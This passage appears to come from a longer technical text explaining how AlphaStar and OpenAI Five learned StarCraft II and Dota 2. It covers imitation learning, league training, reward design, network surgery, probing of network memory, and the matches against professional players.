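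It is unclear how much the finished program relied on this memory. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind study of learning from replays alone, compared imitation agents with and without memory. Against a bot that comes with the game, the agent with AlphaStar's type of memory won 70% of its games, while the agent without memory won 84%. An agent with a newer type of memory won 89% after twice as much training. But beating a scripted bot may not require much memory, and these agents had only learned to copy people, not from their own wins and losses.

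The network doesn't score 10²⁶ actions one at a time. It builds an action from parts, and each choice depends on the ones before:

P(action) = P(type) × P(delay | type) × P(queue | type, delay) × P(units | all of these) × P(target | all of these)

For example, the network might choose "attack", then how long to wait before observing the game again, then whether the order should replace the current one or follow it. Next it picks units from the list one by one, and finally a target. An army of 50 units contains about 10¹⁵ possible groups, and the network can send each group to any of 65,536 points. Choosing in steps reduces this to a few dozen small choices in a row.

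AlphaStar then waits for the next observation. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that it uses no search-based planning, whereas Libratus owed most of its advantage over earlier programs to search. Looking ahead in StarCraft would require predicting what the hidden enemy will do and how each fight will turn out, and Vinyals and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on an imperfect model of this kind. Mathieu and colleagues did improve a weaker imitation agent by adding search, which raised its rating from 1,425 to 1,578. The final AlphaStar scored 2,968 on the same scale without search.

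DeepMind also limited how much AlphaStar could see and do. It views the map through a movable camera, and moving the camera uses an action. It can take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. About 110 milliseconds pass between an observation and the resulting action. The network also sets in advance when it will next observe the game, after 370 milliseconds on average, so it can react late to unexpected events. An imitation agent that had to use the camera beat the game's "elite" bot in 87% of games, compared with 96% for an agent that didn't.

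### Learning from 971,000 replays

Blizzard, the company that makes StarCraft, had released a large collection of anonymized game recordings. DeepMind used 971,000 of them, all from players in the top 22% of the rankings. For each recorded step, the network received what the player could see and produced probabilities for each part of the next action. Training then adjusted the network to give a higher probability to the action the player actually took. DeepMind trained one network for each of the three races, finishing with 16,000 games won by very strong players.

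Imitation alone produced a player better than 84% of the people on the public server. The breadth of the examples seems to have helped. In experiments by Mathieu and colleagues, an agent trained only on high-ranked games beat the built-in bot 65% of the time, while one trained on over 40 times as many games of more mixed quality won 84%. An agent trained first on the larger set and then on the high-ranked games won 89%.

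DeepMind also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z, from each replay. It lists the first 20 units and buildings in the order the player made them, along with the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input, but z was left blank 10% of the time. A single network could therefore learn many openings, and the trainers could request one by supplying its z. The summary describes AlphaStar's own plan and contains no guess about the opponent's.

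### Reinforcement learning that stays close to human play

In the second stage, the network played complete games and received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It learned by policy gradient, with a separate value function that estimated the expected result from the current position.

A player can open well and still lose through a later blunder. To avoid blaming the opening, the team added a rule called the upgoing policy update. It compares the value V(sₜ) expected at step t with

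Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action was at least as good as expected,
Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Suppose an opening raises the expected result from 0 to 0.4, and the agent then blunders and loses. The final result is −1, which would count heavily against the opening. The upgoing rule stops at the blunder and uses 0.4, so the opening becomes more likely. In a test against fixed opponents, adding this rule raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%.

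Discovering new strategies was harder. An agent that fights well with ground units will usually lose when it first tries aircraft, because building and using them takes thousands of well-chosen actions. Trial and error therefore leads it to avoid aircraft. DeepMind's first remedy was a penalty that grew as the network's action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. The second was to give the agent a z from a human replay in many training games, with extra reward for following it. For the opening, this reward depended on the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the agent's build order into the human one.

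Vinyals and colleagues trained versions without each use of human data to find out what it contributed. These tests used one map, only games of Protoss against Protoss, and roughly a twentieth as many steps as the real training run. The ratings use an Elo scale, on which stronger players score higher. A program that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" bot 418 and its "elite" bot 603.

| Use of human games | Rating |
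|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from that network | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary z | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the "very easy" bot. A longer run might have done better, so the test doesn't rule out learning StarCraft from nothing. But human games did more than provide a head start. Reinforcement learning from the imitation network added only 84 points when the agent was free to drift away from human play, and penalizing that drift added another 380. Libratus and Pluribus didn't need human games because CFR tries the alternatives systematically and doesn't rely on finding a good one by chance.

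### Choosing opponents

Self-play in StarCraft can cycle, as the bettor and caller did in the poker example, so an agent may lose to a strategy it learned to beat long before. An older method called fictitious self-play avoids this by choosing opponents at random from all past versions of the agent. This resembles CFR's averaging, and in two-player zero-sum games the resulting mixture approaches an equilibrium. But many past versions are so weak that the agent learns nothing from beating them again.

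DeepMind's version, prioritized fictitious self-play, gives agent A the past opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where x_B is A's win rate against B, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The usual choice of f is (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that A often loses to. A larger p favours them more strongly. An alternative, x(1 − x), favours opponents of about A's own strength and gives a struggling agent games it can learn from. The table shows the result for three opponents, with p = 2.

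| A's win rate against the opponent | Chance of selection, all equal | With (1 − x)² | With x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The first rule pushes the agent to do well against the opponents it struggles against most, not just on average. This matters a great deal in a game with cycles, because a rare but effective counter-strategy hardly affects an average over hundreds of opponents.

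Another test compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column measures how much the agent forgot, using its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the training run.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
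| Half current, half prioritized past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained with plain self-play learned fast but forgot a lot. Adding games against prioritized past opponents kept the speed and removed most of the forgetting. OpenAI Five trained against a simpler mixture of its current and past versions.

### Opponents whose job is to find weaknesses

Past versions of an agent tend to share its blind spots. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's summary of the finished project, compares the solution to a player who practises with friends. The friends look for flaws in the player's game and keep exploiting them until the player learns to cope, rather than trying to become champions themselves.

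The league had twelve learning agents, and each regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the pool of opponents. By the end, the pool held almost 900 players.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
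| Main exploiter | 3 | The current main agents, or their earlier versions if it wins too rarely | After every copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

A main exploiter looks for any way to beat the current main agents. Once it beats all three in more than 70% of games, or reaches its time limit, a copy joins the pool and the exploiter starts again from human-like play. A league exploiter does the same against the whole pool, looking for strategies that no agent there can counter. Neither type has to play well in general. Among the Protoss agents, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents.

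Adding main exploiters to the small test league raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By the paper's formula, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about two games in three against the version trained without exploiters. A measure of how well the league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. The ratings come from games against other agents DeepMind had trained, including early members of the full league, so they are weak evidence of how well the agent handles unusual human play.

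The main exploiters became less successful over the full training run, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. They also found that the main agents improved against 17 strategies kept out of the league, such as attacking very early with defensive cannons. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, built their own version of the league and saw the same decline in the exploiters. They think the exploiters, which always started again from imitation, could no longer find weaknesses that were still there. The falling success rate is consistent with both explanations, so it is evidence that the main agents got stronger only if the exploiters were good at finding weaknesses.

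The league also depended on a great deal of computing power. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculated in *TStarBot-X* that it ran 192,000 games at once on 3,072 specialized processor cores, half of which trained the networks while the other half chose actions. The Tencent team tried to reproduce the method for Zerg against Zerg with 288 graphics processors. Their agents kept improving, but within five days the league had settled into a narrow range of strategies. To restore variety, they trained six separate imitation agents on different kinds of human games and used them as starting points for exploiters. In their setting, then, exploiters needed more human examples to generate enough new strategies.

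### A value function that saw both sides

During training, AlphaStar's value function received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own, but the policy, which chooses the actions, never received the opponent's. The value function contains about 84 million of the system's 139 million weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and DeepMind left it out when AlphaStar played people.

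This extra information helps the value function separate luck from skill. Suppose an agent attacks without scouting and the enemy base turns out to be nearly empty. A value function based only on the agent's view would rate the position before the attack as even, and so give the attack too much credit for the win. A value function whose input includes the enemy base would already predict a win and give the attack less credit. AIVAT reduced the effect of luck on Pluribus's results in a similar way.

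When Vinyals and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed set of ten exploiters, it won 82% of its games if the value function could see the opponent's side during training and 22% if it couldn't. Both agents played without this information, so a player doesn't need it to win, but learning from wins and losses was much harder when the expected result was estimated from only one side of the game. The comparison used a limited amount of training, and the agent trained without the extra information might have caught up later.

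### What AlphaStar carries into a game

In league training, AlphaStar plays a population of opponents and has to learn one policy that works against all of them. The matchmaker records each agent's results against every other agent, but uses them only to choose pairings. Apart from what is visible on the map, the network's input about its opponent is little more than the opponent's chosen race and any upgrades a human player would know about.

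AlphaStar's weights don't change when it plays people. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, which announced the public test in July 2019, said it would not learn from players' games. Its recurrent memory covers only the current game, so someone who beat it with a trick would next face the same network with no record of that trick.

Within a game, the network can react to what it scouts, and it may have learned to treat certain buildings as signs of certain plans. This would be an opponent model in Albrecht and Stone's broad sense, learned from thousands of opponents and applied to whoever is playing. Huang and colleagues point out that AlphaStar does not explicitly predict the opponent's strategy, and they concluded from watching its published games that it rarely scouted effectively.

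### The Battle.net test

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's public game server, which pairs players of similar rating. Players on the European server could agree to face AlphaStar, and most did, but they were not told which games were against it. AlphaStar played under anonymous account names and had no information about who its opponents were. It played on four of the seven maps then in use, because Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier and DeepMind chose not to retrain AlphaStar.

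Vinyals (2019) reports 360 games in total in *Reporting Summary*, a form published with the paper. For each race, the imitation-only version played 30 games, a version from day 27 of league training played 60, and the final version played 30. The team stopped testing the day-27 version because its accounts had lost their anonymity, although its rating was still rising. They spread the final version's games over several accounts to make it harder to recognize.

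| Race played by AlphaStar | Rating | Ranked players below it | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings are in Grandmaster, though the usual summary, "above 99.8% of ranked players", slightly overstates the Zerg result. About 90,000 players were ranked in Europe at the time, so about 60 were rated above the Protoss agent and more than 200 above the Zerg agent. Dario Wünsch, a professional known as TLO who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, had an average rating of 6,336, higher than any of the three. AlphaStar was among the strongest few hundred players in Europe, but the test is no evidence that it was superhuman.

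The ratings are also approximate. DeepMind calculated them with Blizzard's formula, in which a player rated 568 points above an opponent wins about 84% of the time. By that formula, a rating based on 30 games has a standard error of roughly 130 to 160 points. The Protoss agent was probably stronger than the Zerg agent, but its lead over the Terran agent could easily be luck.

Because AlphaStar played anonymously, opponents played their normal game, which is what a rating should measure. But anonymity also made the test easier, since opponents couldn't study AlphaStar and return with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues write that the conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". An equilibrium strategy would resist such exploitation, but a rating from single games can't show whether AlphaStar's strategy was close to one.

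### The dispute over fairness

In January 2019, DeepMind revealed that an earlier version of AlphaStar had beaten TLO and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz (known as MaNa), by five games to none each. Those games used a single map and only the Protoss race, which was not TLO's usual choice. This version could also see the whole map at once, except for enemy units hidden by the fog of war, and give orders anywhere without moving a camera.

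In its January announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind argued that the program had won through better decisions, not speed or its wider view of the map. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and took 350 milliseconds to react. A new version that had to move the game camera was almost as strong in internal tests, although MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition game. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either professional.

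Average action rates don't show what the actions were for. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) found from the replays that MaNa's fastest moments came early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's fastest moments came in battle, where each action moved a unit or picked a target. It also gave its orders directly, by unit and coordinate, so it couldn't misclick.

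Korzekwa then compared peak speeds over five seconds of combat. In 15 games between professionals, he found nobody who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 actions per minute, excluding repeated clicks and orders to buildings. AlphaStar exceeded 400 in 14 battles against MaNa and 500 in six of them, and its peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won. He concluded that its speed probably influenced the results substantially, but cautioned that he was no expert at the game and had to judge for himself which actions belonged to a battle. His figures still make DeepMind's original explanation hard to accept as stated, though they can't show that AlphaStar would have lost at human speed.

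The version that played on Battle.net used the camera and had a stricter limit on actions. In replays that players believed showed AlphaStar, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, none of them in combat. The paper's figures, which count only actions that have an effect, show that AlphaStar averaged slightly more per minute than its human opponents with every race, but had lower peaks. TLO thought its control was excellent but within what a person could in theory achieve. AlphaStar still had some advantages, because it could select any group of units instantly and its input included details that people have to remember or work out, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy.

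The small-scale tests suggest that the final version did not depend on raw speed. Halving the limit on actions lowered the agent's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. A quarter of the original limit gave a rating of 1,419, and double the limit gave 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have spent their training perfecting control of individual units instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

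## OpenAI Five: Dota 2 from self-play at scale

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without the human replays and league of specialist opponents that AlphaStar needed to learn StarCraft II. OpenAI (2018) reported that the networks started with random settings and that in the first games the heroes walked aimlessly around the map. The company used a standard algorithm on a very large scale, although it had expected games this long to need new kinds of algorithm, such as hierarchical methods, in which one part of a program sets subgoals for another.

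### Inputs, actions and five copies of one network

At each step OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 numbers from the game instead of a picture. They cover the position, recent health and other details of up to 189 units, the heroes' items and abilities, and a coarse map. Berner and colleagues withheld whatever the fog of war would hide from a person. The input does include some memory of the enemy. When an enemy hero disappears into the fog, the input repeats what was last visible and adds the time since then.

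The network condenses these numbers and passes them to a recurrent memory of 4,096 units, which holds 84% of the network's 159 million weights. Simple output layers then use the memory to choose an action and estimate future reward. Five copies of the network run at once, one for each hero, each with its own memory. Their inputs are nearly identical because teammates share what they see, so an extra input identifies the hero each copy controls.

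An action consists of a command, such as attacking or casting a spell, and usually a target. The network has between 8,000 and 80,000 options on an average step, depending on the hero. It acts on every fourth frame of the game, or 7.5 times a second. The game keeps running while the network computes, so each action responds to the previous observation. OpenAI Five therefore reacts to a surprise after 167 to 267 milliseconds, or 217 on average. People take about 250 milliseconds in simple visual tests, and Berner and colleagues think players are probably slower during a Dota game. OpenAI Five also has the advantage of receiving every unit's details at once, while a person has to click to see some of them.

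### What OpenAI left out or scripted

The program could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed a few items that let one player control several units at once, because supporting them would have taken extra engineering. Hand-written rules determined which abilities a hero improved, which items it bought and which of those it kept ready for use. They also controlled the courier, which carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

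During training, the program randomly varied the shopping lists so that the network would face opponents with unusual items. It drew the added items from what people usually buy for each hero, which was the system's only use of human game data.

The small pool of heroes is the most important restriction, because much of a Dota player's knowledge concerns how particular heroes combine. In a small test, training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%. But after OpenAI (2019) trained the full-scale program with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, the program played the new heroes at about the 95th percentile of players. It was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before its match with the world champions.

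### The learning rule and the reward

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one batch of games can change the policy. Let A be an action's advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. Let k be the action's new probability divided by its probability under the version that played the game. Training increases the average of

min(k · A, clip(k, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

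where "clip" raises k to 0.8 if it is lower and cuts it to 1.2 if it is higher. Suppose the network attacked with a probability of 10% and the attack went well. Raising the probability to 12% increases the expression, but raising it further adds nothing, so the update has no reason to go beyond 12%. The limit is useful because games played by the old policy are poor evidence about a very different one.

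A reward for winning alone would come only once in about 20,000 steps, so OpenAI added rewards for things that players generally consider good. The staff chose the size of each reward at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and barely changed them afterwards.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying one of the enemy's outermost towers | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
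| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gained it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |

The program subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own, so a team can gain only at the other's expense. It also multiplies every reward by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, except the reward for winning. Heroes become so powerful late in the game that learning would otherwise concentrate on the last stage.

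Another setting, which OpenAI called team spirit, determines how far teammates share their rewards. If a hero earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, for an average of 2. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 and each of the others 0.6. At τ = 1, all five receive 2. A low τ makes it easier for each copy to learn which of its own actions helped, while at τ = 1 each copy is rewarded only for what is good for the team. OpenAI raised τ to 1 during training.

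In a small test, Berner and colleagues removed every reward except the one for winning or losing. The program learned more slowly but still came to consistently beat a hand-written program that plays far below professional level. Nobody has tested whether it could have reached the top level without the other rewards.

### Opponents, variety and scale

The current version played against itself in 80% of training games and against an earlier version in the other 20%, so that it would not forget how to beat old strategies. The program gave each past version i a score qᵢ and chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Whenever the current version beat past version i, that version's score fell by

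0.01 / (N · pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions. A loss left the score unchanged. Opponents that had become too easy therefore dropped out, and those that still won games stayed in. Dividing by pᵢ gives a rarely chosen version a larger deduction for each defeat, which makes up for its having fewer chances to lose.

Self-play could still have produced a program that played well only against opponents with its own habits. OpenAI had encountered this problem in March 2017, when an early program for a simpler version of the game beat other programs but played poorly against people. It began to beat people after the team randomized the units' health, speed and starting level during training. OpenAI Five trained with similar variations, and with random teams of heroes. Such variation is an alternative to modelling individual opponents, because the policy learns in advance to handle a wide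 range of situations.

By April 2019 the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, or 250 years per day of training. At the peak, 1,536 graphics processors updated the network in batches of about 3 million steps. Updating the network took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days over ten months. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total is about 7 × 10²² operations. Berner and colleagues estimate that these updates made up only about 30% of the cost, since playing the games also required many processors.

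The learning method needed a great deal of data, partly because it could use each sample only about once. In early training, reusing data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Training on data a few minutes old also slowed learning considerably.

### Surgery and Rerun

Dota's publisher regularly changes the rules, and OpenAI kept adding inputs and actions to the program. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so the team developed methods, which it called surgery, for adapting the trained network to the changes.

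For example, suppose a layer computes y = Wx from its inputs x, and the team wants to add new inputs z. It can replace the layer with

y = Wx + 0 · z.

The weights added for new information start at zero, so the network at first plays exactly as before. Training then moves them away from zero if the information helps. When the team gave the network control of a new action, the team enabled it in a few training games at first and gradually increased the share. OpenAI made more than twenty such changes, and in April 2019 it moved the program to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against the world champions.

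To check how much time and computation surgery had saved, Berner and colleagues began training a second program, Rerun, from scratch in May 2019. Rerun used the final rules, network design and inputs throughout. After two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original computation, it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training it.

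Rerun shows that the original result was not a lucky training run, and that the long series of operations had left OpenAI Five weaker than it could have been. However, the second run benefited from everything the team had learned during the first, so a fifth of the computing would not have been enough for the first run. Rerun's 98% win rate was also against a single, closely related program. Because strategies in Dota 2 can form cycles, that win rate doesn't show that Rerun would have been harder for people to exploit.

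### Choosing heroes by minimax

Before a competitive game, the teams take turns choosing heroes, and both sides see every choice. OpenAI Five had trained only with random teams and had never learned to choose heroes. It had an output that predicted its probability of winning, and at the start of a game this prediction depended mainly on each side's heroes. With 17 heroes, there are 6,188 possible first teams and 792 possible second teams from the remaining 12. OpenAI computed the prediction for all 4,900,896 combinations in advance.

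A separate drafting program then worked backwards from the completed teams, assuming that the opponent would always make the choice that was worst for OpenAI Five. Suppose one hero would give OpenAI Five a 70% or 48% chance of winning, depending on the opponent's reply, and another would give it 60% or 55%. The program would pick the second hero, because its worst case is 55% rather than 48%.

This is the minimax reasoning behind equilibrium play in poker, and it likewise doesn't require predicting what a particular opponent tends to choose. Its protection depends on the predicted probabilities, though, and these came from games in which OpenAI Five played both sides. Using them to draft in effect assumes that people will play each hero as OpenAI Five would. For instance, the drafting program rated Earthshaker low because the network had trouble with an ability that creates a barrier on the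 map. A human team that used the barrier well would be stronger than predicted.

In the first game against the world champions, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team chose its first hero. The humans may have made a mistake, or they may have been able to play that hero better than the program could.

### The match against OG

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five became the first program to beat the reigning world champions of an esport when it defeated OG in a best-of-three match. It won the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

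Two games are little evidence, since an evenly matched team would win both a quarter of the time. The program's longer record is more convincing. After losing two games at a tournament in August 2018, it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams from October onwards, including the two against OG. An evenly matched team would do this about once in 4,000 attempts. This figure is only a rough guide, because the games involved four teams, and some used heroes chosen in advance or gave both sides the same ones.

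OG also played a reduced game, with 17 heroes to choose from. The match is evidence that OpenAI Five could beat the best team in the world at this version of Dota 2, but not that it could have done so with all 117 heroes.

OpenAI attributed the improvement since August to eight times as much training, with no fundamental change of method. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, but those games used newer rules that only the final version had trained under.

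### Reading the network's memory

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Jonathan Raiman, Susan Zhang and Filip Wolski trained small decoder networks to predict later events in a game from the contents of OpenAI Five's recurrent memory. They were mainly interested in plans. OpenAI Five carried out attacks that seemed to take minutes to prepare, although nobody had programmed it to set itself goals and each of its training updates traced the effects of actions through only 16 steps of memory, or about two seconds.

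One decoder might predict whether this hero will help destroy a certain enemy tower, and another whether the enemy will destroy one of the hero's own team's buildings. The target for each prediction is

yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The target is 1 just before the event and smaller the further away it is. At 7.5 steps a second, it is about 0.78 half a minute before, 0.61 a minute before and 0.47 a minute and a half before. If the event never happens, the target is 0.

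A decoder's output therefore combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.4 could mean that a tower is certain to fall in 110 seconds, or that it has about an even chance of falling in 30 seconds.

Training data came in 34-second slices, too short to show what would happen a minute later. The researchers used the decoder's own prediction at the end of a slice in place of the missing future. If the tower was still standing at that point and the decoder predicted 0.8, the target at the start of the slice was 0.8 × γ²⁵⁶, or about 0.6. In this way, the predictions gradually came to reflect events beyond the end of a slice.

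Training the decoders for towers and other buildings did not change the network they read from, so any information they extracted was there because the network had learned to play the game.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski tested decoders on versions of the network from different stages of training. They measured recall, the share of actual events that a decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms. Predictions of the team's own objectives peaked by version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000. This is probably because a team's next target depends partly on its own choices, while the enemy's depends on heroes who are often out of sight.

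They also found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to complete it. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of OG's base. When a human player came back to defend it, the prediction disappeared.

These examples show that the memory held information about where the team was heading, but they don't establish that it held a plan. Berner and colleagues note that the network may have intended to attack the tower, or may have been doing as much damage as possible from moment to moment. Even in the second case, if the network always behaves a certain way when its heroes gather in the middle, a decoder can learn that a tower usually falls soon afterwards. The examples also concern OpenAI Five's own targets, and there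 are no published scores for predicting what OG would attack.

### Who did the inferring

It can be hard to tell whether a decoder found an answer in the memory or worked it out from simpler facts stored there. For *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues trained a small language model on more than two million computer-generated poker hands, then tried to read the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, from the model's internal state. A linear decoder, which can only add up weighted inputs, was right about 80% of the time, and a decoder with an extra layer was right about 98% of the time. The cards were in the model's input, so the stronger decoder may have been doing some of the classifying. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski also used decoders with more than one layer.

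One remedy is a baseline decoder that works directly from the program's input. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used one with three language models that played simple games against opponents with hidden strategies. A decoder given the raw game history estimated how often an opponent chose each action almost as well as one given the model's internal state, since the task requires little more than counting past actions. The raw history was of little use to a linear decoder for identifying which of two types an opponent belonged to, but the internal state helped, so the model had done some of the inferring.

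A similar question applies to the network that Mohan (2026) trained with PPO in *IRumAI* to play Indian rummy, a card game in which players draw and discard cards to form sets and runs. A linear decoder used the network's internal state to predict the 13 cards most likely to be in the opponent's hand. It found 47.2% of the opponent's cards, compared with 37.3% for a method that treated every unseen card as equally likely. Mohan concludes that the network had learned to infer hidden cards from the opponent's draws and discards.

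But the network's input includes a list of the cards the opponent has picked up from the open pile. Anyone who sees the opponent pick up the seven of hearts knows it is probably still in their hand. Mohan doesn't report how well a decoder could do with that list alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from inference. At most, the network had learned something like a poker range, an estimate of hidden cards based on public actions.

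No such comparison exists for OpenAI Five. Its input includes where each enemy hero was last visible, how long ago that was, and the health of every tower. If three enemy heroes disappeared near a damaged tower ten seconds ago, a decoder given only the input might predict the attack quite well.

### Whether the program used the information

Information can be present in a network without affecting its moves, so researchers can test for an effect by changing the internal state and watching what the program does. Sobotka and colleagues pushed their models' internal states towards a different belief about the opponent. In the simplest games, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. In a small poker game, one of the models did no better than chance. The models also often failed to act on useful information they had about their opponents.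 In the simplest games, the best reply to the opponent strategy that the decoder read out would have earned more than the model's own choice about 95% of the time.

Those general language models had not been trained to win these games, so OpenAI Five may well have made better use of what it stored. But one reason for caution is that its memory serves both the policy and the value function. When the enemy destroys a tower, the enemy heroes receive a reward, and the program subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from its own heroes' rewards. The value function therefore has to anticipate enemy attacks to predict future reward accurately. So training would tend to store information about attacks in the memory even if the policy never used it. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski did not alter the memory to see whether the heroes would defend a different tower.

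### When a network learns about individuals

Predicting an attack is also different from learning how a particular player tends to behave. The clearest evidence that a recurrent network can learn this without a dedicated component comes from a cooperative game. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train agents to cook soup with partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve. The agent was not told its partner's speeds, but it could decide which job the partner did.

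At the start of an episode, linear decoders could not extract any information about the partner from the agent's memory. Their accuracy rose as the agent watched the partner work, including with partners it had not met in training. The agent also used what it learned, since it tended to give partners the job they were faster at. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, output fell and then recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

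In a second condition, the agent met the same variety of partners but could not choose their jobs. Its memory then held much less information about their speeds than in the first condition, and less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents develop such representations when they can put them to use. They tested one game, in which the agent could use this knowledge unusually directly, so it is unclear how far the result applies to competitive games.

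If it does carry over, OpenAI Five had little reason to learn about individual opponents. It trained only against versions of itself, and although their heroes and items varied, their habits varied much less than those of human teams. A policy that played well against all of them could win without identifying which one it faced. The network's memory also would not have helped from one game to the next, because its weights did not change when it played people.

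### Predicting an attack and attributing a belief

If OpenAI Five's memory held an accurate forecast that the enemy would attack the top tower, that forecast would be a model of the opponent in Albrecht and Stone's broad sense. It would not be theory of mind, though, because a forecast of what someone will do need not represent what they know or want.

The difference shows when a player is mistaken. For example, an enemy scout might see three of OpenAI Five's heroes waiting beside the top tower before they leave through the fog. The tower would then be undefended, but the enemy would still believe it was guarded. A predictor that uses only the heroes' real positions would predict an attack, while one that also tracks the enemy's beliefs would predict that the enemy stays away.

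Some researchers have built networks to model other agents. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), ToMnet and its relatives learn to do this by watching the agents' behaviour, and can infer false beliefs when those agents see only part of their surroundings. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a separate network with a more limited task, estimating the identities of an opponent's hidden pieces. It learned from self-play games in which those identities were known. Its designers call it a belief network, but the "beliefs" are the program's estimates of the pieces, not estimates of what the opponent believes.

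Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in the same restricted sense and note that it need not match the word's meaning in the philosophy of mind. Neither study that decoded OpenAI Five's memory reports a false-belief test. Such a test would compare pairs of game positions that differ only in what the enemy has seen, and check whether the decoded prediction, and then the heroes' behaviour, also differed.

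## How people and algorithms beat these programs

Apart from Libratus's overnight additions, none of the four programs learned from its games against people, so anyone who found a weakness could use it again the next day. A single defeat does not prove such a weakness, because strong players lose games too. It matters more what the opponent did, how the program responded, whether the tactic worked again and whether anyone fixed the fault. In poker, researchers have also used an algorithm to search a program's whole strategy for weaknesses.

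### The bets that Claudico misread

In the spring of 2015, almost two years before Libratus played, Carnegie Mellon University staged the first match between a computer and professionals at no-limit hold'em. Claudico, a program built by Sandholm, Brown and Sam Ganzfried, played 20,000 hands each against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all specialists in the two-player game. Together the four players won 732,713 chips, or about 92 mbb/game. Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482 (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*).

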